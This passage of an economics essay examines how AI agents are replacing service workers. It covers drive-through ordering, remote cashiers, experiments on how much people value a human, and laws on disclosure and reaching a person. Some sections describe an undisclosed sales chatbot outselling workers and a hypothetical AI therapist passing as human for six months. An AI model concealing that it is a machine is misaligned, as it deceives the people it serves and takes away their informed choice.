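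The gain in accuracy is about ten more correct orders out of 120, so it may be partly due to chance. The AI sites' small lead over the main study could easily be due to chance too. Still, an AI order taker that makes about as many mistakes as people do is a big change from the one McDonald's shut down.

AI order-taking doesn't seem to speed up drive-throughs. In 2026, Intouch Insight found that service averaged 5 minutes 14 seconds at AI sites and 5 minutes 15 seconds on other visits to the same three chains. It had found AI sites faster in 2025, but that comparison was with the average for all the chains it studied, some of which were slow for other reasons. Fortune (2024) reports a similar advantage at Wendy's first AI restaurant, in Columbus, Ohio, which served cars 22 seconds faster than the regional average. The kitchen probably limits speed more than the person taking orders does.

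AI order takers offered customers an extra item 20 percentage points more often than the same chains did in the main study, and they don't skip the offer when the line is long. Larger orders could be worth as much to a restaurant owner as the saved labour.

In the 2025 study, 62 percent of the AI's wrong orders involved a change to a standard item. Employees took over from the AI on 21 percent of orders, usually because it couldn't make a change, answer a question or deal with an item that had run out. They got 95 percent of those orders right, compared with 81 percent when the AI worked alone, although the orders they took over were presumably harder. The 95 percent is a rough figure because employees handled only about 25 orders.

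Suppliers and menus also seem to matter a great deal. In another Intouch Insight study, described in The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*, employees stepped in on 3 percent of AI orders at the chicken chain Bojangles, 30 percent at Taco Bell and 33 percent at Wendy's. The article attributes Bojangles' low rate to its supplier, Hi Auto, but reads much like an advertisement for the company. A simpler menu could also explain part of the difference.

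### What happens to the order taker

Only 6 percent of US restaurants used AI to take orders at the start of 2026, according to a National Restaurant Association report summarised by the trade news site Restaurant Dive. The big chains are moving faster. By July, Taco Bell had voice AI at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, as Revell (2026) reports in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*. By December, the AI at Checkers & Rally's was taking 1.1 million orders a month, and the share that needed a worker's help had halved since January.

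McDonald's has started again with a voice agent called Archy, built on Google's technology. In June 2026 it was testing Archy at five restaurants, and a franchise owner wrote that 90 percent of orders had needed no human help (ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) quotes the post). In September the company said that Archy was more than 90 percent accurate. Accuracy is a different measure, because an order can go through without help and still be wrong. The US rollout starts in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

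McDonald's finance chief, Ian Borden, told investors that Archy could eventually save at least 50 hours of labour a week in a typical restaurant (Durbin (2026), in *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover*). Across about 13,600 US restaurants, that would be 680,000 hours a week, the equivalent of 17,000 full-time jobs. At the median pay for cashiers, the saved hours would be worth about $41,000 a year to each restaurant.

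Borden said the company didn't intend to reduce staffing, and that employees could spend the time saved on hospitality or on breading chicken by hand. But McDonald's also promised investors efficiency gains of roughly $100,000 a year for the average US restaurant. If employees spend all the saved hours on other work, none of that money can come from wages. Franchisees run most of the restaurants, and the company's plan requires them to spend an additional $800,000 each over time, partly covered by McDonald's. They will have a strong reason to cut hours even if the company doesn't intend them to.

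Where employers don't cut workers' hours, the job may get better. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) describes taking orders by headset as the hardest job in the dinner rush, because one worker has to serve a line of cars over road noise. Taco Bell says its workers quit less now that they don't have to take every order. This is the company's own claim, and restaurants with AI may also differ from the others in pay or management.

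### A face without a body

Some early AI order takers relied mostly on people. Presto Automation sold a drive-through system called Presto Voice, which it said needed almost no human help. In January 2025, the SEC (2025), the US regulator of listed companies, announced that Presto had settled charges of misleading investors. The SEC's order says that workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of the drive-through orders. Presto's high completion rate counted an order as automated unless restaurant staff helped with it, even if a worker abroad had corrected it. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, every order at some locations needed a person.

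How much this shows about AI depends on who counts as a human helper. But it also shows that an order taker can work from another continent without customers noticing.

A few restaurants in New York did the same thing openly. In April 2024 the New York Times reported that cashiers in the Philippines were taking orders over Zoom at Sansan Chicken and several other restaurants, appearing on a screen by the counter. They earned about $3 an hour, when the city's minimum wage was $16. They could greet customers and explain the menu, while the kitchen staff handed over the food.

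These customers could see a cashier's face at the counter, but the cashier was somewhere else. If they valued being served by a person, the restaurant kept at least some of that value without employing anyone locally to provide it. Being human therefore protects a New York cashier's job only if customers want the cashier to be in the room.

The remote cashiers are cheap enough to compete with software for now. At the 6.3 cents a minute in OpenAI's example, a voice agent costs $3.78 for an hour of continuous talk, compared with $3 for the cashier. But the restaurant doesn't pay for the agent between customers, so if customers talk for 20 minutes in an hour, the agent costs $1.26. A remote cashier who covers three quiet restaurants would cost each one $1 an hour, which is less than the agent.

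### Why waiters, cashiers and baristas are still there

The economist Adam Ozimek argues in EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* that many jobs survive automation because customers want a person, and his main example is the waiter. The restaurant chain Chili's introduced tablets at 125 locations in 2013 that let diners order and pay at the table. Thousands of restaurants now have them, and many others let customers order by phone, but the United States still has about 1.9 million waiters. At Olive Garden, diners can do everything on the tablet, but a waiter still greets them, offers to take the order and checks on them during the meal.

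A tablet can take a diner's order and payment, but somebody still has to carry the plates, clear the table and notice that a child has spilled her drink, so Ozimek goes too far in calling the waiter's job "fully automated for over a decade". Waiters are also cheap for many employers, because federal law lets restaurants pay tipped workers as little as $2.13 an hour if tips make up the rest of the minimum wage. A restaurant that needs someone to carry the food therefore saves little by automating orders and payments.

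His point about expensive restaurants is more convincing. They use tablets less and add staff to pull out chairs or advise on wine, so their customers are paying for service beyond what the meal requires. At cheaper places, millions of people collect their own food from a counter. Some diners want a waiter, but their preference doesn't explain all 1.9 million jobs.

Self-checkout is a better test, because scanning and taking payment are most of a cashier's work. Ozimek counts 3.2 million remaining cashiers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects cashier jobs to fall by 6.5 percent by 2035. For waiters, Ozimek cites an earlier Bureau forecast of a 1 percent decline over a decade, but the Bureau now projects 2 percent growth. Some shops have brought cashiers back. The American discount chain Dollar General removed self-checkout from thousands of stores in 2024, mainly to reduce losses from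 theft and unscanned goods. Booths, an upmarket grocer in northern England, announced in 2023 that it would remove the machines from nearly all its shops because customers found them slow, unreliable and impersonal.

The difference affects how long the jobs will last. At Dollar General, better cameras or scales could make cashiers unnecessary. At Booths, a faster machine would resolve two of the three complaints, but some customers would presumably still prefer a person.

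Starbucks is often cited as a company that automated too far. According to Imas's *What will be scarce?*, it cut staff and mechanised more of its coffee-making, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay in the cafés. Imas takes the reversal as evidence that hospitality has value even in a very standardised business.

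The extra baristas probably helped bring customers back to Starbucks, but the company changed its seating at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. More baristas also make drinks faster when the shop is full, and customers who came back for a shorter queue would be just as happy if a machine shortened it.

Chick-fil-A has refused to automate order taking at its drive-throughs. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, told CNBC that the order takers' hospitality was too important. Employees often walk along the line of cars with tablets, and Susskind thinks that talking to them makes the wait more tolerable. Chick-fil-A had the slowest drive-throughs of the 13 chains in the 2026 study, at 7 minutes 6 seconds, but 98 percent of its visitors were satisfied, compared with 93.8 percent overall. The food may explain that satisfaction, but the result shows that a chain can keep its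 order takers and satisfy nearly all its customers despite slow service.

### The receptionist's job, task by task

At the medical clinic described at the beginning, software could do most of the receptionist's work in that hour, but the remaining tasks would go to different places.

| Task | Where it could go | What the clinic would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Answering calls and booking appointments | Voice agent or online booking | Someone to take calls the agent can't finish |
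| Checking patients in | App or kiosk | Help for people who can't use it |
| Taking payments | App or kiosk | A billing clerk for disputes |
| Finding the missing page of a form | Disappears if an online form rejects blanks | A way to handle documents from elsewhere |
| Letting the late patient in | A fixed rule, or the practice manager | Someone who can make exceptions |
| Calming the frightened man | A nurse, or a receptionist on video | Someone who notices that he is afraid |
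| Catching the woman who faints | A nurse or medical assistant | A person within sight of the waiting room |
| Accepting deliveries and handling disturbances | Another worker on site | Someone free to leave their own work |

A clinic's kiosk can shift some of a receptionist's work to nurses and patients. If the kiosk confuses one patient in ten and a nurse has to help, the clinic may have replaced a receptionist's time with that of a nurse, who earns much more. Each interruption also delays the nurse's other patients. Patients take over some of the receptionist's work when they type in their own addresses and insurance numbers.

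A clinic could reduce its receptionists' work more by replacing visits with online services than by using an avatar at the desk. A patient who has a video appointment doesn't check in at a desk, hand over a form or sit in the waiting room, and one who renews a prescription online doesn't need an appointment. However, the patients who still come in are likely to be older or sicker and to need more help.

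A chain of clinics could give the remaining conversations to a receptionist on video. Suppose five clinics each need her for six minutes an hour, at random times. She is busy only half the time, but a patient who asks for her has about a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of finding her already talking to someone at another clinic. If two receptionists share ten clinics, the chance that both are busy falls to about 23 percent. Large chains can therefore give better service with the same number of staff per clinic, while an independent clinic can't share a receptionist unless it buys the service from an outside company.

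Even with a good video service, a clinic needs someone nearby who can catch a patient who is falling. In a large clinic, a nurse or assistant may always be close enough. In a small one, the receptionist may stay and learn to take blood pressure or prepare examination rooms. Official statistics might then count her as a medical assistant and record one fewer receptionist job, although she still works there.

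## How much people value being served by a human being

A receptionist on video might be able to calm the frightened man at the clinic. Whether an avatar could do it with the same words and voice depends on how much he values being spoken to by a person. In experiments that change only whether people believe they are dealing with a person or a machine, they usually feel somewhat less comforted when they believe it is a machine. They are much less consistent about paying or waiting for a person.

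### Separating the person from the quality

Let V(words, belief) be what a service is worth to a customer, given its words and her belief about who supplied them. Researchers can measure it in money, choices or ratings. The gap between an ordinary human service and an openly artificial one is then

V(human's words, "human") − V(AI's words, "AI")
= [V(human's words, "human") − V(AI's words, "human")] + [V(AI's words, "human") − V(AI's words, "AI")]

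The human premium is how much more people value a service because they believe a human provided it, apart from any difference in quality. To measure it, researchers show everyone the same words and tell some people that a person wrote them and others that an AI did. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a paper on AI-generated art, calls such label studies "clean" because only the belief changes.

A survey that asks "Would you prefer a human?" measures only people's guess at the total difference between human and AI service, including any difference in quality. Someone who has just struggled with a bad chatbot will say yes, even if she doesn't care who corrects her bill. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work, but none of them had to pay, and some may have expected the human work to be better.

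In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the start of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of a published author. Half believed the author had written it, and half knew ChatGPT had. Participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. A randomly drawn price then determined whether they got to read it, so they had no reason to bid more or less than it was worth to them.

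The AI label lowered people's ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations but hardly changed how much money or work they offered for it. Average bids differed by 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent, and offers of work by less than 2 percent. Nearly 37 percent of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label barely changed their bids either.

The stakes were tiny, and participants bid only after they had become absorbed in the story. They also bid in private, and some people may pay for human work partly to be seen doing so. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people say they would pay extra for a person to do the work.

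### When the caller is selling something

The sales experiment mentioned in the discussion of debt collection found a far larger effect. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers, who according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* were customers of a financial services company, to tightly scripted sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't disclose what it was, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut its sales by about 80 percent, to about four-fifths of what an inexperienced worker sold (4 × 0.2 = 0.8).

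Only part of this drop reflects the value people place on being served by a human. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and had shorter calls, so they probably heard less of the pitch. They also judged the chatbot less knowledgeable than other customers did, although it was the same chatbot. These doubts about quality could fade as people get used to capable agents, and the drop was smaller among customers who had used AI before. It was also smaller when the disclosure came late in the call. Many people also want an excuse to end a sales call, and they can cut a machine short without feeling rude.

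In other settings the label has no effect. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies. The arguments shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. A caller who wants to know why her bill went up is probably more like these readers than like the customers on the sales calls, because she wants an explanation and can check it against the bill.

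### Feeling heard

One would expect the speaker's identity to matter most when people want comfort. For *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with, then varied whether an AI or a human wrote the reply and which of the two it was labeled as coming from. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but people felt less heard if they believed that an AI had replied. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the labels were true, people felt equally heard by either, so the AI's advantage in quality was about as large as the premium people placed on a human reply.

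Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) examined the premium in more detail in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. People described a recent emotional experience, and an AI wrote every reply. Those who thought a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic than those who thought an AI had. In one of the main studies, the gap was 0.34 standard deviations, so a typical person in the "human" group gave a higher rating than about 63 percent of the "AI" group.

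People seem willing to believe that a machine has understood them, but not that it cares about them. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that labeling a reply as human or AI hardly mattered when the reply mainly showed that the writer understood the person's feelings. The label did matter when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern.

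Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the studies with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4. The label made a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. This is fair evidence that the premium persists with newer models, but not that it has grown, since only 272 people remained after exclusions. Zhao again found a clear gap for shared feeling and concern, and a smaller one for understanding that could be due to chance.

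In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people also rated the same advice as less empathic and less reliable if they thought it came from an AI, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation each. They found it equally easy to understand. Advice labelled as coming from a human working with an AI was rated no better than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. A clinic that employs a nurse to answer patients may therefore lose the advantage of a human reply if it tells them she uses AI to write it.

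### What people choose

The label experiments assigned people to a source, but patients and customers can often choose one. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between truthfully labelled replies from a person and from ChatGPT, then rate the reply they received. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as a father's death. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives, and the researchers had new replies written for them.

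| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Trained crisis responders and the best online writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | Strangers online, each writing to one person | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings measure empathy, except in the first study, where they combine several questions. In every study, people chose humans more often but rated the AI replies higher. These replies were correctly labeled as AI, so in these studies the AI's better writing outweighed any penalty for the label.

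The preference for humans is real but weak. Choosing at random would have given humans 50 percent of the choices, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. Participants also did not have to wait longer or pay more to choose a person. Those who chose before seeing any reply may have expected the human one to be better, which is also a problem with surveys. That explanation is less convincing for the first three studies, where participants kept seeing replies from both sources and still chose humans more often overall.

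Rubin and colleagues let people choose between waiting for a human reply and getting a chatbot's reply immediately. According to Nautilus, 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply, while 60 percent preferred the chatbot's. The two-year figure is hard to take literally, because a kind message about a recent quarrel would be of little use by then. Perhaps these participants were expressing a principle more than a need. Some participants chose to wait just for a person to read their story, without getting a reply. This is more telling, because how well a reply is written can't explain their choice.

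### What the person adds

*Beauty Is Human* lists three common explanations of the premium: people value the effort behind a work, its connection to its maker, and the fact that a human mind has experiences of its own. Wenger and colleagues found support for the effort explanation. In their second study, each extra point of effort that people saw in a human reply was associated with a rise of 1.0 point in its empathy rating, compared with 0.6 for an AI reply. But people thought the AI had made more effort, and ordinary human replies often seemed to involve little.

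The sociologist Allison Pugh offers a fuller account in *The Last Human Job* (2024), based on interviews with and observation of therapists, doctors, teachers and others. She calls their work connective labour, in which the worker sees the other person and reflects that understanding back, and the other person recognises it. On this view, a pupil works harder because someone whose opinion he cares about has noticed him, not because the praise is well phrased. Being seen is therefore a large part of what care and teaching produce, and the lesson or treatment depends on it.

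Rubin and colleagues' results fit Pugh's account, especially the finding that some people would wait just to have a human read what they wrote. The results of Yin and colleagues and of Wenger and colleagues are harder to explain, because people felt more heard by an AI's words than by a stranger's. Pugh could answer that feeling seen is different from being seen, and that a stranger who types one reply has barely seen the person either. Testing Pugh's argument would require comparing an AI with someone like a teacher or nurse who had known the person for a year, and none of these experiments did that.

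Pugh also warns that employers make this work worse with tight schedules and checklists. A receptionist with forty seconds per patient may be too rushed to notice anyone. If the employer then finds that patients don't mind an avatar, that mostly reflects the schedule rather than how much patients value being served by a person.

Alex Imas offers a different explanation, scarcity. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Imas reports that being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to the value of an AI-made one. People apparently felt that somebody could always produce more of the AI work, however few copies existed.

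These percentages don't directly measure the human premium, because they don't show how the two kinds of print compared when there were many copies. Columbia Business School describes other experiments in which people valued art labelled as AI-generated 62 percent lower than art labelled as human-made. The human work gained value only when people saw it next to AI-labelled work, so part of the premium may come from the contrast.

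Imas extends the argument to teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers, whose attention is also scarce. When a good teacher spends an hour with one child, other children miss out on that hour, whereas an AI tutor can teach every child at once. The argument seems plausible for a teacher parents compete for. It is much less plausible for a call-centre worker, because callers get whoever is free and gain no status from it. The art experiment tested neither kind of service.

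### Jobs people would keep human

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. To try to remove quality as a factor, they had participants judge each job first with today's AI in mind, then with an AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30 percent of occupations to 58 percent.

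Most resistance to automation is about how well AI performs and would probably weaken as AI improves. But people still opposed automating about 12 percent of occupations because they thought it morally wrong. The table gives some repugnance scores, on a seven-point scale, from *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

| Occupation | Repugnance at using AI (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
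| Childcare staff | 5.86 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in administrative law | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Switchboard operators, including answering services | 2.52 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

The 23,570 ratings average about 25 per occupation, so small differences between jobs mean little. The gap between therapists and switchboard operators is far too large for the small number of ratings to matter. Cashiers were among the jobs where acceptance of automation was ahead of what AI could do. The public clearly distinguishes a worker's physical presence from their being human, since cashiers are physically present but people place little value on having a human in the job.

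These are people's views about what society should allow, which may differ from what they choose for themselves as customers. A parent who finds AI childcare repugnant might still hand a child a talking tablet for an hour, and a shopper who approves of automated checkouts might queue for a cashier. Riley similarly warns in SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) that people may be less comfortable with automation once it is happening to them. The same article reports that 94 percent of respondents favoured using today's AI to assist workers. This seems at odds with the medical advice experiment, where the human adviser's premium disappeared when an AI helped. Perhaps people like the idea of AI assistance in general but not when they are the patient.

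Evidence may not change people's moral objections to AI. In a survey described in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a majority of AI's opponents said they wouldn't change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. If there are enough such people, they could keep a service staffed by humans through law or custom, even where most customers would accept a machine.

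### When people would rather have the machine

Speed is the most common reason people choose an AI over a human. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' study who chose the AI mainly wanted an immediate answer or were curious. Speed may also have motivated many of the 78 percent of job applicants who picked an AI interviewer. These people may still value dealing with a human, but less than they value saving time.

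Freedom from judgement is a stronger challenge to the human premium, because it can make the premium negative. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people answer personal health questions from a figure on a screen. People who believed a computer controlled the figure were less afraid to disclose things, tried less to make a good impression and showed sadness more openly than those who believed a person controlled it.

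A borrower explaining how he lost his money may find it less embarrassing to talk to an AI agent than to a person. So may a teenager in a small town whose doctor's receptionist knows her mother. Avoiding embarrassment doesn't guarantee privacy, though, because a company may record every word its voice agent hears. The teenager may leave a more complete record than if she had spoken to the receptionist.

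People also credit machines with having no agenda. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 302 people about using AI either to check that others follow moral rules or to make moral decisions. People were more open to AI as a checker, and 35 percent of those asked about that role mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent of those asked about decisions. A customer who suspects that a clerk has favourites might similarly trust an AI agent to apply a refund policy evenly, but she may overlook the motives of the company that runs the agent.

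### A therapist who turns out to be an AI

Suppose a woman sees a therapist by video every week for six months. She sleeps better and makes peace with her sister. Then she learns that the therapist was an avatar run by a language model.

People who feel better after confiding in someone they believe is human might get much of the same benefit if they believed they were talking to an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people confided in a partner for 25 minutes and benefited emotionally whether they believed the partner was human or an AI. Putting a problem into words for an attentive listener seems to account for some of the benefit.

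How she sees her past changes. She thought that someone had been glad when she phoned her sister, and had perhaps worried about her between sessions, but nobody had. Shared feeling and concern are also the part of empathy that people value less when they know a machine is replying.

Her anger can't be used to measure the human premium, because the company also lied to her, which is a separate wrong. If it had told her at the start that she was talking to an AI, she would have heard the same words and probably felt a little less comforted, but she would not have been lied to. And if an untrained actor had read the AI's lines on camera, she would have been talking to a human being and would still feel cheated.

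People may lose something when an AI serves them in place of a person, even if they never find out. In a study by Rubin and colleagues, half of the participants received an AI's reply but believed a person had sent it, and they were more satisfied than the other half. Yet most people would deny that the best service is an AI that lies about being human, which suggests that feelings are not all that matters.

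The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a reason for rejecting it in the essay *Death* (1970). He argues that discovering a betrayal hurts because the betrayal was already bad before anyone found out. On this view, the woman lost something in her first session. Someone who thinks only experiences can be good or bad for a person would answer that she was fine until the discovery, and that the company's fault was exposing her to the risk of finding out. No experiment can settle this, because a loss that nobody notices won't appear in ratings. But a company could ask clients beforehand whether they would want to know. If they say yes, the company wrongs them by staying silent, whichever view is right.

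Secrecy is also unlikely to last across thousands of clients. Each discovery would give other people reason to wonder whether their own therapists are human, even when they are. Rubin and colleagues found that participants rated a supposedly human reply as less empathic the more they suspected that AI had edited it, although Zhao's smaller replication couldn't confirm this. A therapist who works by video, unlike one in the same room, may soon have to prove that she is human before clients will value her for it. Clients' preference for a human may therefore protect jobs done in person better than the same jobs done by telephone or video, even where that preference is equally strong.

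## Laws and liability that keep a person in the service

Since 2 August 2026, it has been illegal in the European Union for a company to build an AI therapist and pass it off as human. The company can comply by telling clients at the start of the first session that they are talking to an AI, though it probably also has to remind them from time to time.

Laws that require employers to tell customers they are dealing with an AI agent still allow its use, but can make it less effective. In one case, disclosure cut a chatbot's sales by about 80 percent. Where customers have a right to reach a person, employers must keep enough workers to serve those who ask. Other laws reserve work for licensed people or set a minimum number of staff, so employers can't replace those people however good the AI is. Most jobs in call centres, reception, shops and restaurants aren't protected by licensing or minimum-staffing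 laws.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out that this duty falls on the company that supplies the system, not the business that uses it. A clinic in Lyon that buys a voice agent therefore depends on its supplier to build in the notice.

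The EU has postponed some of the Act's deadlines, but not the one for systems that talk directly to people, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. An amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) adds that providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to synthetic speech, images and text.

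In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) recommends that a voice agent say that it is an AI at the start of a call. A tone, the word "assistant" or a line in the terms and conditions isn't enough. The agent must also disclose what it is when someone asks. The Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations, such as complaints, health advice and calls with elderly people. Providers can skip the notice only where there is "almost no doubt left" that the person is dealing with a machine, and a lifelike robotic pet doesn't qualify. A notice would probably not help a care-home resident who forgets it within a minute.

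The disclosure duty covers automation but not assistance. Call-centre workers don't have to mention the AI if they read out its suggestions or properly review its drafts before sending them. A tutoring service run like the British trial, in which tutors approved each of the AI's messages, probably wouldn't have to give notice either. This gives employers a modest reason to keep a worker between the AI and the customer. The Commission adds that employers can't avoid the duty merely by making it possible for someone to step in.

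### Consent before an AI phones

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A company needs a person's consent before calling them with such a voice, and the consent must be written for telemarketing calls. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) notes that these requirements apply even when a live worker controls the voice.

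The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices in robocalls concerns calls that a company makes, so it doesn't stop an AI agent from answering a helpline. The FCC (2024) announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal, but Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA as Artificial/Pre-Recorded* (2024) explains that the ruling doesn't ban AI.

Human telemarketers may still phone many people who never agreed to a call, which gives them an advantage over AI in cold calling. Someone who receives an illegal AI call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law deliberately. In the earlier cost example, an AI agent saved $1.90 per contact, so one $500 award would cancel the savings from about 260 calls. The FCC's ruling has been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts don't have to follow the agency's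 reading of this law.

### A right to reach a person

Article 50 of the AI Act requires only that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", in the wording reproduced by Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. It does not give people a right to speak to a human, although some trade articles claim that the Act does. The confusion may come from the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, which require someone to supervise the system but don't require anyone to take calls.

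Other EU laws give rights of this kind, but they are too narrow to help someone whose broadband is down. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can usually ask for human intervention when a company makes a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, such as refusing a loan. Since June 2026, EU rules have also let people who buy financial services online ask for a person before they sign.

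Spain has gone much further with its customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025). Companies may use bots, but not as the only channel. A customer can ask for a person at any point in a call or chat, and companies must answer 95 percent of these requests in under three minutes on average. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a human supervisor. The binding provision gives companies twelve months to adapt, although the preamble mentions six. *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026) gives the deadline as 28 December 2026.

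The law covers water, energy, post and passenger transport companies of any size. It also covers other consumer businesses that have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million on the balance sheet. A neighbourhood restaurant or small private clinic is normally exempt. Telecoms companies, which get many service calls, have a weaker duty. They may offer a human agent last and don't have to offer a supervisor.

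The three-minute target could preserve more jobs than the number of requests alone would require. Suppose calls last six minutes on average and arrive at random. Ten requests an hour would fill one worker's time, but by the standard formula for telephone queues, a company needs three workers on duty to answer 95 percent within three minutes. With 100 requests an hour, enough to fill ten workers' time, it needs 14. Workers at small companies would therefore be idle for the largest share of their time, which gives these companies good reason to share a call centre. That call centre can be abroad, because the law applies wherever the worker is.

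### The American bill

In July 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. It would require businesses that use AI for customer service to disclose it at the start of each contact and immediately transfer anyone who asks to a person based in the United States. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

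Mitchell (2025) reports in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* that industry analysts fear the bill would create more problems than it solves. One problem is that the AI rule, as written, applies to every for-profit business, with no exemption for small firms or for calls outside opening hours. A pizzeria that uses a voice agent to take messages at night would have to pay someone to stand by or switch the agent off and leave calls unanswered.

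The bill also penalises offshoring. An employer with at least 50 call-centre workers would have to give the government 120 days' notice before moving 30 percent or more of a centre's work abroad. The employer would then go on a public list for up to five years and generally lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans.

The Communications Workers of America, a union, supports the bill as protection against both AI and offshoring, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. But the penalties don't apply to a company that replaces its staff with AI. A company could lose its grants for moving 100 jobs to Manila but not for giving the same calls to a voice agent, so the bill could push some employers from offshoring to automation. How many American jobs the bill saved would depend mostly on how often callers asked for a person.

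### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. A page it linked to ruled this out, and Air Canada refused a refund. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

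Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

The decision has limits. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court. Moffatt also had to show that Air Canada had been careless, not just that the chatbot was wrong, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them.

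Small claims alone are a weak reason to keep a worker. Air Canada would probably have been liable if an employee had given the same advice, so this kind of liability favours whichever makes fewer expensive mistakes, the person or the machine. In the earlier example with the $6 worker, the agent saves money as long as its mistakes cost less than $4.80 per finished contact. If every mistake cost as much as Moffatt's, roughly US$600, the agent would break even with one mistake in every 125 contacts. If only one wronged customer in fifty claimed, it would break even with mistakes in 40 percent of contacts.

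### Work reserved for people

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets only licensed professionals provide therapy. These professionals can lose their licences, while a company can pay damages but has no therapist's licence to lose. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and, with some conditions, notes, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions on its own. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed similar limits in the same year.

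The best argument for the Illinois law is that patients often can't tell good therapy from conversation that merely feels good. The main argument against it is that many people can't find or afford a therapist. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and someone in distress can still confide in a general chatbot. The law may therefore deter developers who would have tested an AI therapist carefully, while leaving people with products not designed for therapy.

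Licences also determine where an AI agent has to hand a customer over to a person. American states license insurance agents, which may be one reason eHealth's voice agent screened callers and left the selling to people.

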